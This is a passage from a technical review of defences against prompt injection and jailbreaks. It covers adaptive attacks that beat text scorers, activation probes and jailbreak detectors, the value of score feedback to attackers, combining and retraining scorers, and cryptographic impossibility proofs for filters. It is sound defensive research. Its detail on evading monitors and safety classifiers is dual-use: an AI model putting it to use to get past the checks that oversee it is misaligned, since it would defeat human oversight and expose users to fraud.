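Separate budgets stopped the remaining attacks, but when the system rejected flagged calls, the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.2% under the simplified PACT. A better scorer would narrow this gap. The scorer used here had an AUROC of 0.71 on targets, so the threshold had to be strict to keep violations within the budget. The runs were also recordings, so the agents could not try another approach after a rejection.

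Replacing flagged values lets the agent complete more tasks but requires a trusted source of correct values. In the invoice example, the system might flag the printer's account number as well as the attacker's, and it could correct the payment only from the supplier register. The guarantee also covers only field values, not whether the agent chose the right tool or left out a necessary step.

### When new attacks differ from the labelled ones

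The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled fields and future ones are equally likely to have appeared in any order. This assumption fails if the labelled attacks come from one source and later attacks from another. Rahman and colleagues show that the expected violation rate can then exceed the budget by as much as the total variation distance between the two sets, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. If that distance is 0.4, a 1% budget guarantees only that the expected violation rate is at most 41%.

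In practice, the thresholds performed much better than this bound. Rahman and colleagues set them on one dataset and tested them under eight changes of model or attack, and violations stayed within a 2% budget in all eight. But fixed thresholds for each role did equally well without the conformal correction, so the result came from setting a separate threshold for each role. The correction did help when the researchers recalibrated on the new data, raising the share of conditions within budget from 89.4% to 97.5%.

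Recalibration can keep violations low even when the scorer has become almost useless, but it can also disrupt much of the agent's legitimate work. The AUROC of one similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.39 when the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent read. New thresholds kept violations at about 0.04%, but the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

An adaptive attacker can break the exchangeability assumption by searching for attacks that score lower than the labelled ones. Rahman and colleagues tested a limited version of this, in which the attacker picked the least detectable of several successful prompts from unfamiliar attack families, and found no target violations. They excluded attackers who use a model's gradients to optimise a prompt. Recalibrating against a new attack also requires labelled examples of it, which a developer may not have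 until the attack has succeeded.

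## What happens when attackers adapt to the scorer

Error rates measured on a fixed set of attacks apply to an attacker who gives up after one attempt. A real attacker can change the attack and try again, and how quickly this succeeds depends mainly on what the attacker can find out about the scorer.

### What the attacker can find out

According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's access to a system and knowledge of how it was trained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker has full knowledge of the model, can see its scores, or can see only its final output. An attacker with no access to the target may still be able to practise on a similar scorer.

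An attacker with full knowledge has a copy of the scorer, so they can calculate how each change to a text would alter the score and practise entirely in private. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI's encoder, so a system that uses either one unmodified gives attackers full knowledge of its scorer, though not of its agent. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

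An attacker who can see the score submits a text and revises it based on the score. The attacker can see the score if an application includes it in error messages, or if the attacker opens an account with the same hosted scoring service.

Many attackers learn only whether an attempt succeeded. The fraudster in the invoice example sees whether the money arrives. If it doesn't, the scorer may have blocked the email, the model may have ignored the hidden text, or the bookkeeper may have refused the payment. Even this limited feedback helped the simulated attacker in Ma and colleagues' test. Static attacks never succeeded against PIGuard, but the simulated attacker sometimes did.

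Practising on an open scorer helps attackers defeat a closed one, because scorers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that practice on open models made attacks on Microsoft's closed Prompt Shields more effective. The paper tested only one closed product, and why attacks carry over from one scorer to another remains unclear.

### Why a score reveals more than a refusal

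Suppose a system blocks texts that score 0.7 or more, and a small change lowers the score of an attacker's text from 0.95 to 0.85. Both versions are blocked, so an attacker who sees only refusals can't tell that the change helped and may discard it. If the system reveals the score, the attacker can keep the change and build on it.

An attacker who can see the risk score can improve an attack gradually instead of guessing. Feedback has a similar effect on a lock with ten two-position switches, which opens at only one of its 1,024 settings. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, finding the right setting takes about 512 tries on average. If it displays how many switches are in the right position, 11 tries are always enough. The comparison is inexact because, in language, the effect of one word depends on the others.

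Nasr and colleagues also note that an automated search becomes close to random if its only feedback is success or failure, because it has no way to measure progress. They therefore had a language model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10, based on what the agent did. Hiding the risk score removes a useful signal, but an attacker who can watch the agent can replace part of it.

### Twelve defences under attack

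Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Three rearrange or add to the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four score text, and two use a hidden check. The researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence. Their methods included automated search, language models trained to write attacks, and a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

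They tested the four text scorers on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, travel and messaging tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per case, and it received both the scorer's decision and its confidence score. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Scorer | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
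|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a scorer. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether that resistance would last if PIGuard were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. The scorers did slow attacks, raising the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, counting only successful searches.

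Static attacks never succeeded against the GPT-5 Mini agent, even without a scorer, so a static test would have made any scorer look perfect. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a scorer, 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It succeeded in 81% with ProtectAI's encoder, but that figure leaves out some of the attacker's tasks, so it isn't directly comparable.

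Nasr and colleagues conclude that scorers are a useful but limited part of a defence. Scorers are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks, but combining several did not solve the problem. The researchers gave the attacker generous computing resources to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

### Checks that depend on a secret

DataSentinel and MELON test whether a text changes a model's behaviour, instead of checking for suspicious wording. Both rely on the attacker not knowing how the test works.

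Data Sentinel tells a separate language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so Data Sentinel flags the text. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack it, and in every case the resulting text passed the check and still switched the target model to the attacker's task. The target model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The original task and the attacker's task were both simple text classification, so the experiment did not test an agent using tools.

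MELON runs the agent twice on the same content, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent proposes the same tool call both times, the call probably comes from the content rather than the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attack search was given MELON's full design and 76% when it was given no information about MELON, so keeping the design secret helped only somewhat.

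### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search in 29 scenarios, each combining a task, an agent and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the participants as a group needed fewer queries than the search.

The comparison favours the group because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and an automated search were therefore roughly equal, and the group did better because many different people tried.

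The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced it from 11.1% to 0.4%, but with Prompt Guard 2 in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A scorer is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the rise probably reflects which attackers took part or how much practice they had. Each comparison also covers only one task.

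### A probe on the model's activations

Attackers can easily reword a text, so a scorer might be harder to evade if it relied on how the text affects the model's internal activations. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested such a scorer on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. They first replaced the activations at each layer with the average from runs in which the attack failed. This made little difference in the early layers, but at layer 24 it stopped about nine in ten attacks that had previously succeeded. They then trained a linear probe on that layer's activations.

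The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a test that included 100 harmless questions with attack-like vocabulary, compared with 0.709 for an earlier version of ProtectAI's encoder. The probe also caught every attack disguised in one of five ways, such as replacing letters with digits or words with synonyms.

Wen and colleagues then let an attacker with full knowledge of the model optimise an addition to the attacks that would lower the probe's score. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless texts, the probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the model still followed the attacks. The same addition lowered the text scorer's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%.

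The small drop for the text scorer suggests that the two scorers have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that using both would stop an adaptive attacker, who could optimise against both at once. The sample was also probably small, since all four unrounded detection rates are multiples of one-fortieth. If the test included only 40 attacks, the text scorer's drop amounts to a single attack. The attacks were direct messages to a customer service chatbot, not text planted in an agent's emails or web pages.

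Wen and colleagues recommend using the probe as an additional signal, not as a defence by itself. The 48% figure applies to an attacker who can calculate how each change affects the model's activations, which requires a copy of the model. An outsider attacking a closed model could not do this directly.

### Jailbreak detectors

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers the same advantage against four published jailbreak detectors that use the target model's internal signals. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, then adapted an automated jailbreak to each detector. Before adaptation, the detectors had caught between 38% and 83% of such attacks.

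Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector, MTK, in the same way. The "undetected jailbreaks" columns estimate how often an attack both worked on the model and escaped detection. Each estimate is the product of the two rates, which assumes that whether an attack works is independent of whether it escapes detection.

| Detector | Llama 2: attacks detected | Llama 2: undetected jailbreaks | Vicuna: attacks detected | Vicuna: undetected jailbreaks |
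|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

The four older detectors mostly examine the model's state at one or a few chosen layers, or the size and direction of its gradients. An attacker can make those measurements look harmless while the rest of the computation still produces the jailbreak. MTK follows the prompt through all the layers and, at each one, ranks how close it is to known harmless and harmful prompts.

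MTK's advantage may be partly due to a weaker attack. A ranking changes in jumps, so the attacker could not calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect it and had to use approximations. An attacker who tried variations and compared their scores, as in Nasr and colleagues' search, would not need that calculation. The tests in the table also used two models from 2023, and defences commonly do best in their own developers' tests. MTK's results are promising, but tests by researchers trying to break it would provide stronger evidence.

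### BrowseSafe-Adapt

The attackers in the last two experiments knew everything about the model. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who learns from an agent's behaviour instead. BrowseSafe-Adapt starts with an injection from the BrowseSafe++ web pages and places it in a simulated browser task. If the attack fails, one language model reviews the agent's run and another revises the injection. The process stops when the attack succeeds or after 64 attempts.

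Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,024 tasks with seven agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. Adapted attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% with the other five agents. On 284 tasks, adapted attacks eventually succeeded against all seven agents.

For the two strongest agents, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded 41% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% and 29% of the time, respectively. The invoice fraud is closer to the second group, so an overall success rate can overstate its danger.

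Chen and colleagues then put their own scorer, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the scorer flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the content and continued with the task.

| | Without scorer | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
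| Success within 64 attempts, application changes only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original injection pages, but the attacker eventually succeeded on most tasks. Of the 862 successes, 848 came from pages that passed the scorer. In the other 14, blocking the page achieved the attacker's goal, such as disrupting the task.

In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed an application, the agent also completed the user's task, so users would often have no reason to suspect anything. But after each failed attempt, BrowseSafe-Adapt's attacker can review what the agent did, an advantage that the author of a real web page usually lacks.

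### What adaptive attackers exploit

Many scorers have learned features that usually accompany attacks but that attacks don't need. An attacker can change these features without changing what the text asks the agent to do. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a classifier on the model's first layer caught only 13% of attacks once digits replaced some of the letters, because that layer mostly represents surface features of the text.

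The same reliance on surface features causes false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues switched from ordinary harmless prompts to harmless prompts with sensitive words, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 32% for HSF and from 4% to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a second language model. The rate hardly changed for three of the seven existing detectors tested. For MTK, the rate fell from 5% to 2%, but MTK's reference examples included prompts from the same collection.

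Scorers that interpreted meaning more accurately would still have weaknesses, because some hostile requests resemble ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections, like the hidden passage in the invoice example, were not obviously harmful and did not openly override the user's request, so scorers could not flag them without raising many more false alarms.

A stricter scorer is harder to evade but blocks more harmless text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found this trade-off in Jev, the typed decision model. Jev judges requests strictly, so attacks rarely reverse its decision to block, but it also flags harmless borderline requests.

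Attackers can also try repeatedly, since they may need only one attempt to get past the scorer. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attackers who could react to an agent's earlier responses in 21 scenarios. When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, which is weak evidence of how often an attacker who can continue would succeed.

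### Twenty attempts at a 5% miss rate

Suppose a scorer misses 5% of attacks, and an attacker makes 20 attempts whose outcomes are independent. The probability that the scorer catches all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability of at least one miss is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If a scorer misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 59 attempts has a more than 95% chance of getting at least one past it. Keeping that chance to 5% over 20 attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.26%.

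Real attempts are rarely independent. Most scorers give the same text the same score every time, so repeating a blocked attack unchanged achieves nothing. If a fraudster sends one email to 20 companies that use the same scorer and threshold, it will pass at all of them or at none. A simple calculation that assumes independence therefore overstates the chance that at least one email gets through and understates the chance that all 20 do.

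Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can use each failure to improve the next attempt. The table below shows the size of this effect for BrowseSafe-Guard. Its middle column assumes that every attempt has the same 1.37% chance of success as the original injection. An attack counts as successful only if it achieved its goal, not if it merely passed the scorer.

| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Observed success |
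|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 60% |
| 16 | 20% | 70% |
| 64 | 59% | 84% |

Progress then slowed. If every further batch of eight attempts had succeeded on 60% of the remaining tasks, the total would have reached 84% after 16 attempts and over 99.9% after 64. The actual totals were lower, presumably because the attacks had already succeeded on the easier tasks. A calculation that treats attempts as independent therefore greatly underestimates the early danger if it is based on the first attempt, and overestimates the later danger if it is based on the first eight.

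The best way to test how well a system resists attackers is to run repeated adaptive attacks and report how often they succeed after different numbers of attempts. A single miss rate, even a precise one, doesn't show how attackers' success changes with the number of attempts.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Changing an attack to get past the scorer can make it less effective, as in Biswas's rewriting test. Zhang and colleagues' tests of MTK on Llama 2 show this trade-off more directly because they varied the attack's weight on evasion. In one series, attacks with the lowest weight worked 62% of the time, and MTK detected 80% of them. At the highest weight, MTK detected 29%, but the attacks worked only 21% of the time. The estimated share of attacks that both worked and went undetected hardly changed, from 12% to 15%.

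Evading the scorer doesn't have to make an attack less effective on the agent. In Wen and colleagues' test, the model continued to follow attacks that had evaded the probe. Nasr and colleagues also achieved high success rates in their search, even though every attack had to work on the agent. An attacker who tests against both the scorer and the agent at every step can discard texts that evade the scorer but don't work.

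Failed attempts can also alert the defender, but the scorers that Shire and Kim tested evaluate each input separately, so an attacker can fail many times without affecting the next score. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) discusses scorers that keep a record of earlier queries, which could detect a run of similar queries and block the rest. Researchers first proposed the idea for image classifiers, where an attacker's successive images are nearly identical.

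Detecting attacks by comparing each request with earlier ones is harder when the requests are in natural language. An attacker can express the same request in very different words, so the scorer has to compare meanings. Ordinary users also send many similar requests, so similarity alone isn't evidence of an attack. And an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, so the stored history has to cover every user's traffic.

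Practising in private lets attackers avoid detection, but the attacks they develop may not work on the real target. The addition that halved the probe's detection rate hardly affected the text scorer. None of the injections that Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older Claude model succeeded against the newer Claude models in auto mode. Attackers may therefore still need some attempts on the live system.

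An attacker's risk of being noticed over repeated attempts depends on where the attack appears. A fraudster who sends a company one altered invoice after another gives the bookkeeper many chances to catch the fraud. But someone who controls a web page can revise it every day, and the user of an agent that visits the page may never read it.

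## How far a scorer can be hardened

A developer can harden a scorer against adaptive attackers by retraining it, revealing less about its decisions, combining it with other scorers, keeping untrusted text away from it, or resetting its threshold as attacks change. Each measure helps under some conditions, but none stops an attacker who adapts to it and has enough attempts.

### Retraining on new attacks

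A scorer trained only once gets worse as attacks change, even if nobody is trying to defeat it. Piet, Chow and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A scorer trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the scorer weekly, with its own verdicts as labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% when 0.1% of harmless prompts were flagged, and using human labels instead worked no better.

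Part of this drift is simulated, because the researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks from a website according to their daily popularity. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the scorer. Self-labelling works only while new attacks resemble old ones. If the scorer labels an unfamiliar attack as harmless, the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer for chatbot traffic that the security company Sangfor has retrained in production since April 2026. Two of the researchers work at Sangfor. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system keeps every example that the current scorer gets wrong or scores with low confidence, adds some easier ones and trains a new version. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared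 with 40 to 90 by hand. The system closed 14 of 15 new threats between April and June.

The table gives the scorer's F1 on five of the threats, in the order Sangfor retrained on them. An earlier round of retraining covered a sixth.

| New threat | Original scorer | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
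| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Each round of retraining protected against the threat it targeted but did little against later ones. Retraining can therefore close a known gap within a day, but only after some attacks have got through.

This limit doesn't show up in tests on familiar attacks. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) was 100% accurate on a random sample of the paper's data, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks were of types withheld from training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a gap of 57.2 percentage points between public and new prompts for one guard model, but only 6.5 points for another.

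Keeping up with new attacks is also a different problem from resisting an attacker who targets the scorer. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested the two separately for malware detectors. Regular updates on new samples raised average F1 over time from 0.27 to 0.50, but attackers with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9%. Training on adversarial samples reduced attack success to near zero but left F1 at 0.30. Combining the two methods limited attack success to about 19%.

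Language models show the same weakness when developers train them on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They recommend generating new attacks against the current model throughout training. *CoER* (2026) does this for an agent's model, and six attackers then succeeded in under 0.5% of the runs in which the agent reached the injected text. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on automatically generated injections. Both projects hardened the agent instead of a separate scorer, and their results may not hold for attackers unlike those used in training.

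### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

Hiding the score removes the signal that lets an attacker improve a text gradually, but the attacker still learns something from whether a query is blocked. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, automated attackers that learned only whether the scorer blocked each query got 77% to 80% of 35 harmful requests past it. They could make thousands of queries per request, and in one case up to 250,000. The researchers counted passing the scorer as success and did not check how the protected model would have answered.

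Limiting an attacker's attempts lowers the chance that one gets past the scorer. At the 5% miss rate used earlier, cutting independent attempts from 20 to three reduces the chance of at least one miss from 64% to 14%. If the attacker learns slowly, this limit may matter more than hiding the scorer's results. In early tests for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker that was given the outcomes of its earlier attempts over ten turns did no better than one that repeated its first turn independently. In *CoER*, however, feedback raised attack success from 29.6% to 38.8% with at most three injections per case.

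A system can also lower the threshold after suspicious attempts. In a test of the open-source scorer that Munirathinam describes, ten texts from one source each scored 0.65 and passed a threshold of 0.70. The system then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its next text, which scored 0.63. A text with the same score from another source still passed. The test checked that the software works but did not try it against attackers.

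Tracking each source separately fails if an attacker uses many accounts. The clustering study therefore grouped similar queries from all users and had a second model judge each group. This cut the success rates of the two original attacks to 0% and 9%, but attacks adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100% of the time. Blocking a group also blocks later harmless queries that resemble it.

None of these limits stops an attacker from practicing on a downloaded scorer. They are also hard to apply to indirect injections, because the author of a web page doesn't need an account with the company whose agent reads it.

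### Combining scorers

If two scorers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they both miss only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two scorers that judge the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6%.

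Two scorers' misses can be strongly correlated simply because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose each misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 91% of an unusual type that makes up a tenth of all attacks, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type, both scorers miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3%, of all attacks.

Scorers trained on the same popular public collections are more likely to share blind spots, because an attack type missing from those collections may be unfamiliar to all of them. The three encoders that Biswas tested came from two companies, but all three missed most embedded task changes. The two better ones each missed 69%, so even if their errors were independent, about 48% of these attacks would get past both.

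In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often AI judges missed the same dangerous tool calls, out of 560. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the calls, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. Adding a third Claude model only reduced the number of calls that every judge missed from 29 to 26. Combining judges from different companies had no clear advantage over combining judges from the same one.

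Combining rules with a judge worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the calls and the judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. But the rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them using most of the test cases. They missed 52.9% of cases from outside their usual domain. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so a scorer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination.

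Yang's test used attacks that were not adapted to the scorers. Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted attacks to seven safeguards around a small 2023 model. One safeguard, a guard model, reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%, but a second type succeeded 19% of the time. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference to the first type. In every comparison precise enough to tell, estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how many attacks got through the complete system.

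False alarms also add up, because any one scorer can block a harmless text. Two scorers that each flag 1% of harmless texts can together flag up to 2%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the complete system refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate results.

### Scorers that use different signals

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, first published in April 2026, Munirathinam argues that combining scorers with different mechanisms makes them harder to evade, because an attack has to satisfy several unrelated conditions. In a later test, a detector of changes in writing style missed all 20 attacks adapted to it, but the full set of scorers caught them all. With its trained classifier switched off, the set still caught 14.

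This shows that one scorer can catch attacks that another misses, but the attacks were adapted to only one of them. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks still succeeded when several scorers were combined. They didn't report a separate success rate for combinations, and at least three of their four text scorers were similar fine-tuned encoders. Their finding shows that adding scorers isn't enough, but not how much more effort attackers would need to defeat a more varied combination.

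The best evidence for combining different signals comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes uses a probe on the protected model's activations together with a separate classifier to block jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and nobody found one jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

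Experts had still found such general jailbreaks for an earlier version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The task is also narrower than scoring injections, because detailed weapon-making instructions are harmful in almost any conversation, while a new account number in an invoice is usually legitimate.

### Keeping the attacker's text away from the scorer

A scorer that is a language model can follow instructions in the text it judges. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids much of this risk because it doesn't read tool results. An attacker's text still reaches such a scorer if the agent copies it into a call's arguments, such as the body of an email. Yang notes that an attacker who controls the wording of an action can use that wording to target the scorer.

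Hiding text from a scorer also removes evidence. In the November 2026 test of permission checkers, models that couldn't see tool results approved far more out-of-scope job cancellations because they couldn't tell who owned each job. Cunningham and colleagues also found that context helped, since judging each response together with its prompt, instead of separately, halved the serious weaknesses found per query. That comparison rests on only 13 weaknesses in one system and two in the other.

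The benefit of hiding text is less well measured than this drawback. Biswas's simple message telling the judge that a text was safe raised the judge's miss rate by 10 percentage points, but an attacker who optimised the message could probably raise it further.

A compromise is to have ordinary code extract a few facts in fixed formats and pass only those to the scorer. For the job cancellations, the code could supply the owner's username from the job database, so the scorer wouldn't have to read any free text. This works only if the developer knows in advance which facts matter and the attacker can't change them at their source.

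### Recalibrating as attacks change

Recalibration keeps the same scorer but resets its threshold or adjusts its probabilities using recent data. It takes less work than retraining and can correct a threshold that no longer suits incoming text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block 1% of 805 general instructions and found that the same thresholds blocked a different share of other harmless text.

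However, if attacks start to score like harmless text, no threshold can separate the two. Recalibration can then keep violations low only by disrupting most legitimate work, as it did in the test by Rahman and colleagues.

Attacks in the recent data can also distort the threshold. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 texts, assumes they are all harmless and sets the threshold to flag the 100 with the highest scores. If 60 of those are undetected attacks, the threshold will be higher than intended and more attacks will get through. Someone therefore has to review the highest-scoring texts before they are used to set the threshold.

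Measuring how often a scorer misses attacks requires labelled attacks, since harmless samples contain none to miss. Estimating a miss rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 labelled attacks, and the estimate becomes outdated as attacks change.

Sangfor looks for new threats by measuring how far each conversation is from the scorer's training data, and its staff review any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. Ming and colleagues tested a different system, which adapts only when text looks unusual. It never adapted to either category of misinformation in the table because those texts looked ordinary.

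### Theoretical limits on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can work. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover after a set amount of computing. A standard version takes a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n, a product of two large primes:

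key = r^(2^t) mod n

Someone who knows the two primes can use a shortcut to find the key. Cryptographers believe that everyone else needs about t steps, even with many computers working at once.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with such a key and hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the instruction, but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the attack through or block harmless prompts as well.

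The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals while it runs. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but only if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key for encrypting messages to it. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, even those that run for longer than the model. Its proof constructs a case where whether the output is harmful depends on a hidden message that no practical filter can recover.

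Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot guarantee safety. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but note that attackers have exploited cryptographic weaknesses that at first seemed artificial. The theorems prove that such models exist, but do not show that today's models decode hidden instructions in this way, and they give no miss rate for any real filter.

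The prompt theorems also don't cover checks on what the agent does, such as comparing the account in a payment call with a supplier register.

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that judging outputs by their meaning has limits, because a model can write programs or encoded text, and no general procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. They also argued that a user can obtain a forbidden result by requesting harmless parts separately and combining them.

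The first argument rules out a filter that is always right, but a practical filter can make some errors or block whatever it can't interpret. The second is a more direct problem for scorers that judge each request separately. A scorer with access to the whole session could detect some of these combinations, but not if the attacker gathers the parts from different accounts or services.

### CaMeL and FIDES

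Fixed enforcement uses ordinary code to track where each value came from and apply set rules about its use, without estimating whether a text is an attack. CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One plans the task from the user's request without reading untrusted content, and the other extracts information from that content but can't call tools. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels each value by whether it can be trusted and who may receive it. Before a tool call runs, code checks its arguments against the rules.

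Rahman and colleagues note that such systems can guarantee noninterference, meaning that changes to the untrusted data cannot change the protected values. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the text and however many attempts they make, provided that the labels are correct, the rules are suitable and the enforcement code has no errors. A score can't guarantee this. When Rahman and colleagues set their risk budget to zero, their method gave a similar result, but only for influence that the scorer detects.

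In the invoice example, a rule that kept emailed account numbers out of payment calls would stop the fraud even if the hidden text had fooled every scorer. The rule would also block the legitimate payment, unless the agent could get the printer's account number from a supplier register or the bookkeeper confirmed it.

The drop in task completion therefore depends on how often legitimate work requires untrusted data in a protected argument. In Rahman and colleagues' replay, the simplified version of PACT lowered task completion by about eight percentage points, which gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL or FIDES would lower it.

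Fixed rules also leave some attacks open. False claims in an untrusted report can still end up in a summary, because the summary is supposed to reflect the report. If a system treats the user's calendar as trusted, an attacker who has altered an entry can still control the agent. Fixed rules also have difficulty with action-open requests, where the user wants the document to determine what the agent does. If the system asks the user to approve every exception, users tend to approve too much.

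### Using scores with permissions

A score is still useful where fixed rules can't decide, because it can select the cases that justify a check that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the main one, screened all the traffic, and passed about 10% of it to the main one. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the combination uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half as much.

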